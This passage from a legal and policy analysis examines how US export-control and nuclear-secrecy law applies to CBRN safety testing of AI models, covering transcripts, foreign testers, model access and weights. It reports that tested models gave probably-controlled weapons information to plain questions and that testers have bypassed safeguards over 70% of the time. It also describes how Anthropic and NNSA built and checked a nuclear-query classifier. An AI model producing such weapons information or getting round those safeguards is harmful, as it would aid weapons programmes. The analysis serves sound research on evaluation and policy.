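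The first dispute over transcripts is whether it matters if a human engineer or a model wrote the information. Just Security argues that it doesn't, because the definitions of technology and technical data depend on what information can do. This is convincing because neither definition mentions an author, and instructions for making a weapon are equally dangerous from either source.

The same article reports that the Law Reform Institute, a nonprofit, tested publicly available models from four leading American developers. An expert who had done jurisdiction analyses for DDTC judged whether the answers would probably count as technical data. Every model gave answers that the expert judged probably would, in at least one category of the Munitions List, in response to plain questions with no attempt to bypass the safeguards.

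The institute kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone repeat the tests. The results therefore don't show that the models produced anything on Category XIV, where developers have put much of their effort into refusals. They also aren't independent support for Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, since Schnabel is the institute's president and Khawam is one of its directors. Even so, they make it hard to argue that controlled output is only a theoretical possibility.

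The institute didn't build anything to check whether the instructions worked, and the rules don't resolve how to treat untested instructions. If a model makes a mistake and the transcript contains a production method that would fail, the information isn't "necessary" or "required" for producing anything, so on a literal reading it isn't controlled. But the tester often can't tell without laboratory work that no responsible company would do. It is sensible to treat plausible guidance as if it were correct, although companies will then restrict some worthless material. A company may also argue that the model only repeated published information, which both sets of rules exclude under certain conditions.

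Safeguard-repair datasets are harder still because they mix different kinds of material. Engineers can teach a model to refuse using pairs of dangerous requests and refusals that may contain no controlled information, but training a filter to recognise dangerous answers may require examples of those answers. *Regulating Transfers of AI Algorithms, Training Data and Models*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that the way multilateral export-control standards apply to training data is open to interpretation, and that many governments are unsure how to apply them nationally.

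A company can make this easier by keeping the dangerous answers in a separate file, so that a foreign engineer could work freely with the refusals. The engineer might also run a training job on the dangerous file without opening it, because theoretical access is not a release. The ITAR rule on passwords and decryption keys would still apply, however.

For a large study, the workload may be a bigger obstacle than any of these legal questions. Deciding whether one piece of information is controlled typically takes an expert hours, according to Just Security. Even at one hour each, one expert working full-time would need about fourteen years to classify the 27,766 prompts and responses from the Amazon study. A company would instead sort the conversations by subject and restrict whole groups, which is quick but keeps foreign specialists away from a lot of harmless material.

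AI might help classify this material. Brockmann and Héau think technology is often particularly difficult to classify, but they also describe a South Korean agency that uses an AI system to do a first classification of large numbers of items for nuclear plants. Just Security doubted that automated systems could reliably make these judgements for model outputs. Today's best models have come out since then and would probably do better, but a company would still be liable for their mistakes.

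### Could testing count as "support" for weapons?

A company could avoid deemed exports by assigning its most sensitive tests only to US persons. It would still have to consider section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts US persons' activities rather than exports. Without a licence from BIS, no US person may "support" the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. According to eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, support includes any contract, service or employment "you know may assist or benefit" such work.

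"US person" has a broader meaning here than in the deemed-export rule and includes American companies and anyone in the United States. A British contractor in San Francisco on a work visa is therefore a US person when asking the model to write a controlled transcript, even though the deemed-export rule treats the same contractor as a foreign person when reading one.

The control used to be narrower. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) prohibited only work that a person knew "will directly assist" in making the weapons. BIS dropped the word "directly" in 2021, because the Export Control Reform Act authorises controls on activities that "may support" weapons programmes. The control now applies if a person knows only that the work *may* help, a standard that is easy to meet.

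In July 2024, in response to public requests for clarification, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed revising the definition of "support". The old definition was still in force in August 2026.

The regulation's literal wording can be read to cover an evaluation. A tester tries to get a model to describe how to make a weapon. If the model does so, it has written at least part of a design at the tester's request. The regulation has no exception for research, defence or good intentions.

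Bloomfield and colleagues reject this conclusion. They argue that testing an AI system is fundamentally different from developing a weapon, and that good-faith efforts to prevent misuse shouldn't count as assisting it. The wording of the rule favours their view more than they claim. Support has to be for the making of weapons "in or by any country or destination", and nobody is making weapons in a test. The regulation's own examples of support, such as buying, storing, financing and transporting, are things people do for a real weapons project.

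The rule probably doesn't apply merely because a tester knows that a transcript could leak and help a real project later. A prosecutor might argue that it does, but the same reasoning would cover a good part of science education, since a microbiology lecturer also knows that a student may one day misuse the course. BIS is unlikely to have intended that, and a court is unlikely to accept it. The position would be different if a company knew that a particular participant wanted to build a weapon and let the session continue.

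Bloomfield and colleagues are confident in their answer but want BIS to confirm it in writing. They worry that individual researchers, who face a possible prison sentence if the lawyers turn out to be wrong, may decide to test something else. Researchers cannot rely on silence from BIS. It can notify people individually that an activity needs a licence, but under the regulation the absence of a notice excuses nobody. Applying for a licence is awkward too, because the applicant would seem to concede that a safety test supports a weapons programme.

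An ordinary general authorisation would not solve the problem either. Section 744.6 allows no licence exceptions for chemical and biological weapons support, so a new exception for sharing test material would not remove that section's licence requirement unless BIS also amended the section. The authorisations requested in Lehane's letter would cover "exports" and "deemed exports", which don't obviously include an American working alone with a model. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for an explicit statement that genuine evaluations need no licence under section 744.6, which would suit the purpose better.

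The support rule in section 744.6 does not apply where another department already requires a licence for the same activity. If an American shares Category XIV data with a foreign colleague, for example, the State Department's rules apply instead. But when the American works alone, no foreign person is involved, so the State Department has nothing to license. The support rule is therefore most relevant to the all-American teams that companies might set up to avoid the other controls.

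The criminal law on biological weapons handles purpose much better. Section 175 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or organisation do so. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The definition of "for use as a weapon" excludes "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". The chemical weapons law likewise permits work directly related to protection against such weapons.

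The criminal statute's wording allows a vaccine laboratory to keep a dangerous pathogen. Someone who questions a model to improve its safeguards also has a protective purpose, and holds only text, but section 744.6 contains no similar wording. American law therefore protects defensive work with real pathogens more clearly than questioning a model about them for the same purpose. A tester couldn't use the criminal statute's wording as a defence to an export charge, because that statute applies to agents, toxins and delivery systems. A BIS licence also wouldn't excuse a crime under that statute.

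BIS could borrow the language, however, and the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty behind the American statute, is a good precedent. It combines a ban on helping states acquire biological weapons with a right to exchange scientific information for peaceful purposes. Written guidance could likewise state that testing for a protective purpose is not support. BIS would still have to decide what evidence of that purpose to demand, since anyone who wanted a model's help with a weapon could claim to be testing the model.

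## Nuclear and radiological test material

AI safety tests on nuclear topics come mainly under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes some information secret even if nobody in the government has seen it. Even Americans need a security clearance to read the most sensitive material, so a colleague's nationality hardly matters, and a licence from BIS or DDTC would not remove that requirement. For unclassified nuclear technology, the Energy Department runs its own permission system, which already includes general authorisations.

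### Information that is secret from the start

The Act's secret category is called "Restricted Data". It covers information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Congress created the category in 1946 to continue the tight controls of the wartime bomb project, according to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*.

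Unlike most government secrets, which an official must decide to classify, Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody creates it until officials act to release it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this applies even to an undergraduate who works the information out alone.

A model trained only on public text could therefore produce Restricted Data without access to any secrets, and the tester who prompted it would probably not know. The government can't publish a list of its nuclear secrets for companies to check against, and a company without cleared staff can't ask its own experts. An evaluator who isn't sure whether a biological protocol would work can show it to another biologist, but checking whether a nuclear weapon design is accurate requires someone with a clearance.

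The government has rarely classified private work in this way. The newsletter Secrecy News described a uranium enrichment process called SILEX as the only case, then printed a correction after an Energy Department official remembered at least one more. Both cases involved enrichment technology, so they are weak evidence of how the department would treat a conversation with a chatbot.

### The *Progressive* case

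In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland on how to build a hydrogen bomb, because it considered the contents Restricted Data. Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees for the article. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren, with some reluctance, granted a preliminary injunction against publication.

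The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The magazine then published the article. No appeals court decided whether the government can use the Act to stop someone from publishing material that only combines public sources.

Language models combine public sources all the time, so the government's argument applies well to them. Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" that a court would find a violation if a model assembled nuclear weapons information from public material. That seems too confident, because it rests on one trial judge's preliminary order, which doesn't bind other courts.

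The criminal offence of communicating Restricted Data also requires intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that the data will be used to do so. A tester who shows a transcript to a colleague in order to fix a safeguard would not normally meet either condition. Zhang and Henderson counter that Warren seemed to assume that the magazine had "reason to believe" once he was convinced that the article was dangerous. On that approach, a developer that has publicly warned about its models' nuclear risks could hardly claim ignorance.

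Zhang and Henderson's point is stronger against releasing a model than against testing one. *The Progressive* wanted to publish to the whole world, whereas an evaluation report goes to a few people who are trying to prevent harm. But the Attorney General can ask for an injunction before anyone breaks the law, so a developer could face a court order even if no prosecutor could prove a crime. Zhang and Henderson also think that openly published model weights might be Restricted Data if users could extract nuclear secrets from them.

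### Testing by the government

Anthropic let the government do the most sensitive testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has cleared specialists who can compare a model's answers with classified information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA had been trying since April 2024 to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic model. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

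After a year of this testing, the two organisations began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the steps. NNSA listed warning signs based on what its testers had learned, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and ran artificial test conversations through it. NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the process.

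NNSA and Anthropic used artificial conversations because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. They used more than 300 test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

In these tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged no harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since the only errors were missed queries, these figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. If the test used roughly 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations could easily label all 80 correctly, but it would raise a large number of false alarms in real use, because users seldom ask about weapons.

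Anthropic then used the classifier on a share of real conversations. It flagged some of the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running. It also wrongly flagged people discussing news from the Middle East, until a second tool analysed several flagged conversations together and classified them as harmless. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice, but did not report its error rate on real conversations.

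For export control, the unclassified list is the most useful part of this arrangement because it let engineers build a safeguard without seeing the secrets behind it. The same approach might work for a team that includes foreign nationals. Anthropic doesn't say whether its team included any, and even an unclassified list could contain controlled technology.

The arrangement also depends on NNSA having the time and willingness to help. Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Zhang and Henderson doubt that informal contacts with officials can serve more than a handful of large companies, and want the government to publish thresholds and a clear procedure for other developers. People with security clearances are also scarce. Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security*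 (Federal Register, 2025), gives priority to nuclear security clearances, but its purpose is to speed up work on nuclear energy.

### Part 810 and unclassified nuclear technology

Much nuclear information, such as a company's reactor designs, is neither classified nor public. Part 810, the Energy Department's regulation on assistance to foreign nuclear programmes, covers this information. NNSA's *Annual Report on Part 810 Processing* (2021) explains that the underlying law bars US persons from directly or indirectly helping to produce special nuclear material abroad unless they are authorised under a formal agreement or by the Energy Secretary.

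The regulation applies to most steps in making and using nuclear fuel, including enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors and reprocessing (recovering plutonium and uranium from used fuel). It doesn't apply to uranium mining or publicly available information. But the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* warn that an unpublished analysis of public information may be covered. A model's answer to a difficult reactor question could well be such an analysis.

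Part 810 has its own deemed-export rule, with a third nationality test. The department looks at every citizenship and foreign permanent residency a person currently holds, and generally ignores any citizenship the person has formally renounced. An Iranian-born physicist who became British and gave up Iranian citizenship would count only as British under Part 810, but also as Iranian under the ITAR. If the physicist had kept both citizenships, the company should ask the department for advice. A company doesn't need permission to employ a foreign national who receives no controlled technology.

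Section 810.6 lists the activities that anyone may carry out under a general authorisation. The broadest covers transfers to listed countries and their citizens. The list had 51 destinations in June 2026, when NNSA's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026) announced the latest addition. A company decides for itself whether it qualifies, but can ask the department for an opinion, which normally takes 30 days. It must report the activity within 30 days of starting.

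The department bases the list mainly on "123 agreements", the treaties under which the United States cooperates with other countries on civil nuclear power. Morgan Lewis' *DOE Confirms Changes to Generally Authorized Countries Under Part 810* (2023) explains that when Egypt and Colombia were removed from the list, companies working with them had to apply for specific authorisation, but could continue while they waited if they applied in time. South Africa stayed on the list after its agreement lapsed.

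A second general authorisation covers foreign nationals from countries that aren't on the list. eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* sets four conditions:

- The person works lawfully in the United States for a US employer, as an employee or a contractor.
- The person signs a confidentiality agreement.
- The person has unescorted access to a site licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), under that agency's rules.
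- The employer reports to the Energy Department.

This is close to what AI developers want, because it covers contractors and depends on vetting as well as nationality. But the vetting is for work at a nuclear site. A Chinese engineer with unescorted access to an American power station could read reactor data there without a separate application, but would need one to read a model transcript containing similar data in an AI company's office.

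Other general authorisations cover safety work and emergencies, and some of them still involve the department before work begins. A company that wants to give safety advice to an existing reactor in an unlisted country must notify the department and wait for written approval, which is supposed to take no more than 45 days. In a radiological emergency, the company can go ahead if the department doesn't object within 48 hours.

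### What still needs specific authorisation

Section 810.7 requires specific authorisation for unlisted countries and for the most sensitive technologies, whatever the country. Enrichment and reprocessing are on the sensitive list because they can produce material for a bomb. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 810.7*, an online copy of the rule, this requirement also applies to individual citizens of any foreign country. A nuclear weapons evaluation is more likely to include questions about enrichment than about running a power station, so the general authorisation for friendly countries would often not cover the most important answers.

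The table shows how this works for transcripts that contain non-public information.

| Subject of the transcript | American without a clearance | German colleague | Chinese colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operation | No permission needed | Generally authorised, with a report | Specific authorisation |
| Unclassified enrichment technology | No permission needed | Specific authorisation | Specific authorisation |
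| Restricted Data on weapon design | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The Energy Secretary can grant specific authorisation only with the State Department's agreement and after consulting the Commerce and Defense departments and the NRC. Most of the factors listed in eCFR's *§ 810.9 Grant of specific authorization* concern countries, including whether the recipient's country accepts international nuclear inspections and whether it could get similar technology elsewhere. None concerns an individual's record, although the Secretary may consider anything else that affects American interests.

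Enrichment is subject to further conditions, including written assurances from the foreign government and protection against copying the facility. These make sense for the sale of an enrichment plant, but a company that wants a German physicist to check a model's answer would struggle to apply them.

The process has also been slow. GAO (2014), Congress's auditor, found that from 2008 to 2013 the department missed its 30-day target for the first stage of review on 80 of 89 applications. The final stage, which had no overall target, took longest. In the 2019 fiscal year the department approved 24 applications after an average of nine months, according to Morgan Lewis' *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2019* (2020). It received 36 new applications that year and denied four, according to Morgan Lewis' *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2020* (2021). The Nuclear Energy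 Institute, the industry's lobby group, says in *Export Control Reform* that other leading suppliers take five weeks to three months.

Applications to share technology with foreign employees may take less time than average. Morgan Lewis thought a larger share of such applications could by itself have shortened the reported processing times. Even so, the process usually takes months, which is too long for an evaluation that lasts a few weeks.

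Executive Order 14299, signed in May 2025, required the Energy Secretary to decide each application within 30 days. The period starts only when the application is complete and the department has finished its own analysis, and it excludes time spent waiting for the State Department's agreement or for assurances from a foreign government. An applicant could wait months even if the department meets the deadline.

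Companies also filed more than 600 reports of generally authorised activities in the 2019 fiscal year. General authorisations appear to cover far more routine activity than individual approvals do, although reports and applications aren't equivalent because activities can differ greatly in size. The reports let the department follow what companies are doing without approving each transfer beforehand.

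OpenAI's request would not extend this system to AI testing, because Lehane named only BIS and DDTC, which can't waive Part 810 or declassify Restricted Data. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise urge those two agencies to include nuclear tests in any new exception. The Energy Department would also have to amend section 810.6, and probably section 810.7 if the change covered enrichment. NNSA already reviews Commerce Department license applications for dual-use items for possible links to weapons of mass destruction, according to its *DNN Sentinel* (2026).

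### Radiological tests

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Tests about only these weapons involve little controlled information, because Restricted Data and Part 810 mainly cover nuclear weapons, reactors and the material that fuels them. Part 810 doesn't cover producing medical isotopes when no special nuclear material is involved. It also doesn't cover transporting or storing radioactive waste, unless the work is connected with separating or reprocessing special nuclear material.

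The NRC has separate export rules, in eCFR's *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material*, which would apply to a shipment of a radioactive source but not normally to a conversation about one. A transcript could still include controlled technology for a particular machine on the Commerce list, so someone would have to check it. Most answer keys and participants' plans should need no licence.

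NNSA's work on radiological security also concentrates on radioactive material, which even someone who has read a great deal about radiological weapons would need to make one. NNSA trains trucking companies to protect radioactive shipments and pays for research into oil-exploration tools that don't need radioactive sources.

Yet the radiological domain was the only one where the Amazon study found that the model materially helped untrained people. Under export law, Amazon could probably have shown most of the radiological transcripts to a foreign specialist without asking any agency, so any limits on who read them would have had to come from the company's own security rules.

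## Public information, research exclusions and text written by the model

Export controls do not apply to information that is already public, even if it describes a listed pathogen. But the legal definitions of "public" are narrower than the ordinary meaning, and most of the sensitive material from a CBRN evaluation falls outside them. AI models learn largely from public text, so a developer could argue that a model only repeats what anyone can look up, but that is true of only some answers.

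### What counts as public

Under the EAR, unclassified information is "published" if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists open libraries, open conferences and public websites among its examples. A manuscript under journal review also qualifies, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted. Copyright is not a restriction for this purpose, according to BIS's FAQ *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). A doctoral thesis that isn't readily available in the university library is not published.

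The ITAR term is "public domain", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.34* defines by a closed list of eight channels: bookshops and newsstands, unrestricted subscriptions, second-class mail, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, release with government approval, and fundamental research at American universities. Websites are not on the list. In 2019 a federal trial judge accepted that an online library could count as a library, but refused to treat the whole internet as one.

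The ITAR's definition of technical data also excludes "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities" (eCFR, *§ 120.33 Technical data*). This exclusion would cover an explanation of how bacteria reproduce, but probably not a procedure for altering a particular bacterium, even if every step relied on textbook science.

The EAR and the ITAR both exclude fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* requires that the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A company's laboratory can qualify under the EAR, but the ITAR exclusion covers only accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so an AI developer can't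 use it for its own work.

| Information | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| In a book on general sale | Excluded | Excluded |
| Only on a public website | Excluded | Usually not excluded |
| Presented only at an open conference abroad | Excluded | Not excluded on that ground |
| Company research that the company is free to publish and means to publish | Can be excluded | Not excluded on that ground |
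| Confidential company results | Not excluded | Not excluded |

### Why test results usually fail

BIS gives the example of a joint British and American university project on a dangerous virus, with no restrictions on publication. The two universities can discuss methods and results without a licence, and so can foreign members of the American team. A licence is required only for sending the virus samples to Britain.

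A CBRN evaluation may produce similar information, but the developer rarely intends to publish it. If the question set became public, models could be trained on the answers, and the most detailed transcripts may be too dangerous to release. A contractor who signs a non-disclosure agreement also accepts a restriction on publication.

If researchers voluntarily withhold part of their results because of security concerns, BIS considers that part subject to the EAR. A developer that intended to publish a transcript, then decided it was too dangerous, would therefore make it subject to the EAR. The change isn't retroactive, so having already shown the transcript to a foreign colleague would not be a violation, but showing it to another one afterwards might require a licence.

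University evaluators can lose the exclusion in the same way. BIS accepts a sponsor's review of a paper if its only purpose is to protect patents or catch confidential information that the sponsor supplied. If the sponsor can also keep new findings secret, the research is no longer fundamental. If an AI company gives the university a question set at the start and can stop the university from publishing it, the question set is also subject to the EAR.

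Government funding offers a partial way around this. BIS discusses a Defense Department contract that gives the department ninety days to review papers and a veto over foreign nationals joining the project. If the work would otherwise be fundamental research, the researchers need not worry about the EAR as long as they follow those conditions. An agency that funded an AI evaluation could perhaps approve foreign specialists in the same way. But anything the government then barred from publication would become subject to the EAR, and in a CBRN evaluation the specialists would probably need that material most.

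### When a model writes the answer

Suppose a model trained only on public text writes a procedure for producing a listed toxin. It probably makes no difference that a model wrote it, so the developer would have to rely on the exclusions for public information. The Law Reform Institute gives three reasons in Just Security why those exclusions may not apply.

The main reason is that a model can combine its sources and go beyond them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described such models as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". The institute also points out that some training data may never have met the legal definitions of public, especially the ITAR's, which is a closed list. It argues too that a reply to one user isn't a publication, because it doesn't go to the public.

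The fact that a chatbot's answer goes to a single user matters only if the information is new, because information in a public library stays public however it reaches the reader. For new information, a developer might argue that a public chatbot makes the answer available to everyone who asks. This would be a poor defence in a CBRN evaluation, since testers often use a version with weaker safeguards that the public can't access.

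The institute's tests of public models, described earlier, support its argument but don't prove it. The institute expects a determined user to get much more than it did with plain questions, because professional testers in other research have bypassed models' safeguards more than 70% of the time. But the article doesn't explain how the institute's expert checked whether the answers were already available in bookshops or libraries, in which case they would not have been technical data.

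The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to decide and control what is sent abroad. When a foreign user gets a controlled answer from an American company's model, the institute concludes that the exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access. The company could face civil penalties even if the user tricked the model. The company's position is worse in an evaluation because it has asked the tester to look for dangerous answers.

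### New combinations of public facts

A developer could reply that a model gathering public facts adds nothing to what the public already has. The State Department has been sceptical of this idea. In 2013 it wrote that people could seldom combine public data for use with a military item without drawing on proprietary information or creating a data set that was not itself public.

Stagg, a law firm that specialises in export control, challenged the US State Department in court. It wanted to use published technical information, some of it combined or modified, in its talks and on its website, and feared prosecution. The trial judge ruled that combining or modifying public information doesn't, by itself, remove it from the exclusion. In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), the Second Circuit agreed that the firm's plans needed no licence and dismissed the case because the licensing rules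 no longer put the firm at risk.

The *Stagg* case is useful to developers but limited, because the appeals court set aside the trial judgment and the firm planned to use only information from sources such as bookshops and libraries. The trial judge also left open the possibility of controlling a combination of public facts that adds something beyond the facts themselves. The government had argued that a person with enough expertise to apply public facts to a military item could create new technical data, and a capable model can supply that expertise. The government made a similar argument about combined facts in the *Progressive* case, though under the much stricter law on nuclear secrets.

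Another objection is that controlling an answer achieves little if a foreign model gives the same one. BIS can relax controls on items that buyers can get abroad. But as Just Security points out, it does this case by case for specific items, which works poorly for models that can write something new in response to every prompt.

### Three answers compared

If a tester asks a model how to produce a controlled biological agent and it copies the answer from a textbook on general sale, neither the EAR nor the ITAR controls that answer. This is also true if the model rewords the text, because the exclusions cover information, not particular sentences. DDTC has confirmed that people don't need its approval to republish information they found in a printed book or a public library. Proving where the answer came from is difficult, because someone has to find the book. If the information is found only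 on a website, the EAR does not control it, but the ITAR still may.

The model might assemble its answer from thirty journal articles, each describing one step. If it only lists the findings and names the articles, it has done roughly what Stagg planned, and the answer should be free to share. A more useful answer would choose between conflicting methods, fill the gaps and explain how to make the steps work together. None of the articles contains that connecting material, so a cautious company should treat the material as controlled if it is required to produce the agent. An American colleague could remove it and pass on the rest, but a foreign specialist hired to judge whether the whole procedure would work could then assess very little.

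If the method appears in no publication, the exclusions for public information don't apply, and the answer is controlled if it meets the definition of technical data or of technology for a listed item. It's hard to prove that an answer is new, because a search that finds nothing may have missed an obscure journal. Most testers will also struggle to tell a new answer from one assembled from thirty articles.

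BIS can't easily settle the matter either. It classifies items on request, but under its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, nobody may rely on a classification as a decision that the item is subject to the EAR. A company could ask which list entry fits a transcript and still not know whether the information counts as published.

### First Amendment objections

Under the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, a licensing rule can be a "prior restraint" because it makes people get permission before they speak. Courts usually distrust prior restraints, but they have repeatedly upheld the ITAR's controls on technical data. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reasoned that the ITAR define technical data by its function, not by viewpoint. It therefore applied a less demanding test and upheld the rules because they substantially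 advance an important government interest in controlling the spread of arms information.

In 2016, the Fifth Circuit refused to stop the State Department from enforcing the ITAR against Defense Distributed, a group that wanted to post gun-making files online. The court gave national security more weight than the group's interests at that stage, and did not decide whether the rules were constitutional.

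The State Department may refuse a licence whenever it considers refusal "advisable", and the usual law on challenging agency decisions in court doesn't apply. In *Stagg*, the firm argued that this gave officials unlimited power over speech. The Second Circuit didn't rule on that argument because it had already found that the firm needed no licence. A developer that had been refused a licence might be better placed to get a ruling.

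With AI, it is also unclear whose speech a model's answer is. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects text generated by a language model as the product of a tool, though not necessarily the model as a speaker. They also regard limits on API access to a model as a prior restraint. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 model. Mark and Scher's reasoning could matter in a challenge to an order like this.

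The free-speech argument is weaker for confidential test records, because a developer that sends a transcript to one contractor isn't trying to address the public. In *Mak*, the court relied partly on the fact that the ITAR do not restrict published scholarly work. The secrecy that prevents test results from qualifying as public information therefore also makes them harder to defend as protected speech.

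### Classifying an answer before anyone reads it

A foreign tester who prompts a model reads the answer as it appears. If the answer contains controlled information, that information has already been released, and the company needed approval before anyone knew what the model would write.

Just Security describes the same problem for public chatbots, where users can also lie about their nationality and location. Developers running an evaluation can check who their testers are, but they still have to classify the content. A model that screened its own answers would need to determine whether each one had ever been published.

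A company could have the foreign specialist write the questions and an American run them, read the answers and pass on whatever was uncontrolled. This should work for a fixed question set, but it would work badly for a long conversation, in which each question depends on the last answer. It might also leave the hardest judgements to someone who knows less biology than the specialist.

Just Security recommends "technology control plans", which universities and defence contractors already use. For an AI company, such a plan would include logs of internal conversations with models, staff screening, training and regular audits. The logs would show what a foreign employee had seen, which is useful when investigating a possible violation, but they wouldn't show what the model was about to write.

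### Would publication remove the control?

Under the EAR, publishing the results would generally remove the control. BIS says the rules don't cover technology "made public by the transaction in question" and don't restrict anyone's ability to publish. A developer might therefore need a licence to show a transcript to one South African colleague but not to post it on a public website. The separate rule against supporting weapons programmes could still apply to someone who published a transcript knowing that it might help such a programme.

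BIS has closed this gap for one kind of weapon. Files that a machine can use directly to make certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, remain subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. The definition of "published" contains no similar exception for pathogens or chemical weapons.

The ITAR are stricter about the first disclosure. The trial judge in *Stagg* held that uploading controlled technical data to the public internet is an export, so a developer would need approval before posting it. But she also held that information available through a channel listed in the regulations is public even if the government never authorised its release. The State Department proposed changing this in 2015 but never adopted the change. On her reading, the first person to publish might break the law, but anyone could later copy the material from a library legally.

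Publication would also defeat the purpose of the test. A transcript that contains accurate production guidance would be available to the people the developer wants to stop, and other developers might train models on it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that open access shouldn't be the default for a narrow set of new data about pathogens. It cites experiments in which biological AI models did worse on virus-related tasks when developers left viral data out of training. Further training on some of the missing data improved one model's predictions. The experiments used biological data, not conversations, so they are only indirect evidence about the danger of publishing transcripts.

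The proposal would set five levels of control based on what the data could help a model do, and would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. It would apply to newly created data, and researchers would get a guaranteed decision time and a right of appeal. Under the EAR, publishing dangerous information frees it from control, an odd result that the proposal would avoid.

A developer can still publish the harmless parts of a test (the scores, general method and conclusions) and share them with foreign colleagues, because BIS applies the EAR only to the results that researchers withhold. Sharing the dangerous answers with the foreign specialists who need to check them would still be subject to the EAR.

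## Access to the model itself

A foreign specialist can test an AI model without having a copy of it. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and gives the specialist a login, so the two exchange only prompts and answers. For years, US export rules hardly applied to this kind of access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took a different view and told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use its two newest models.

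Model weights are the numerical parameters of a trained model. Someone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model privately, remove its safeguards and keep using it indefinitely. A user who only has a login can do much less, because the developer can record each prompt and close the account. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border in that case as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

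| What the evaluator receives | Usual position under the EAR |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Sending it abroad is an export, and giving it to a foreign colleague in the United States probably is too |
| Use of the model over a network | Generally not an export of the model |
| The model's answers | May need a licence if they contain controlled information |

Outside evaluators mostly get a login and read the model's answers, as METR did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. If a British toxicologist tested a model this way in a CBRN evaluation, the developer would not normally need a BIS licence to provide the login, but it might need approval to show the toxicologist some of the answers.

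### Why remote use is usually not an export

BIS addressed remote use in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS consistently held that using software in the cloud is not an export as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. But the opinions only interpret the regulations, so they offer less protection than an exclusion in the regulations would.

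The reasoning is that the program stays with the provider. A customer of an online accounting service sends in figures and gets a result, but never receives the software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this reasoning to AI models, since the user sends a prompt and reads a reply without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

Weights are the model itself, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export controls. According to Harvard Law Review, employees who work directly with the weights probably do receive controlled technology if the model is controlled. But controlled technology has to relate to some other item, and that item is hard to name for a model that can do almost anything. A separate list entry for weights would avoid this problem, and BIS briefly had one.

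### Entry 4E091

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Along with worldwide controls on AI chips, the rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Few if any models had reached that level at the time.

The entry did not cover open weights. Reddie explains that nobody can practically contain a model's spread after publication. A foreign evaluator could have downloaded a powerful open model and removed its safeguards at home without a licence, while a less dangerous closed model might have needed one.

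The rule also let certain foreign employees work with controlled weights without a licence. AI companies recruit heavily from abroad, so a developer might otherwise have needed licences for much of its research staff.

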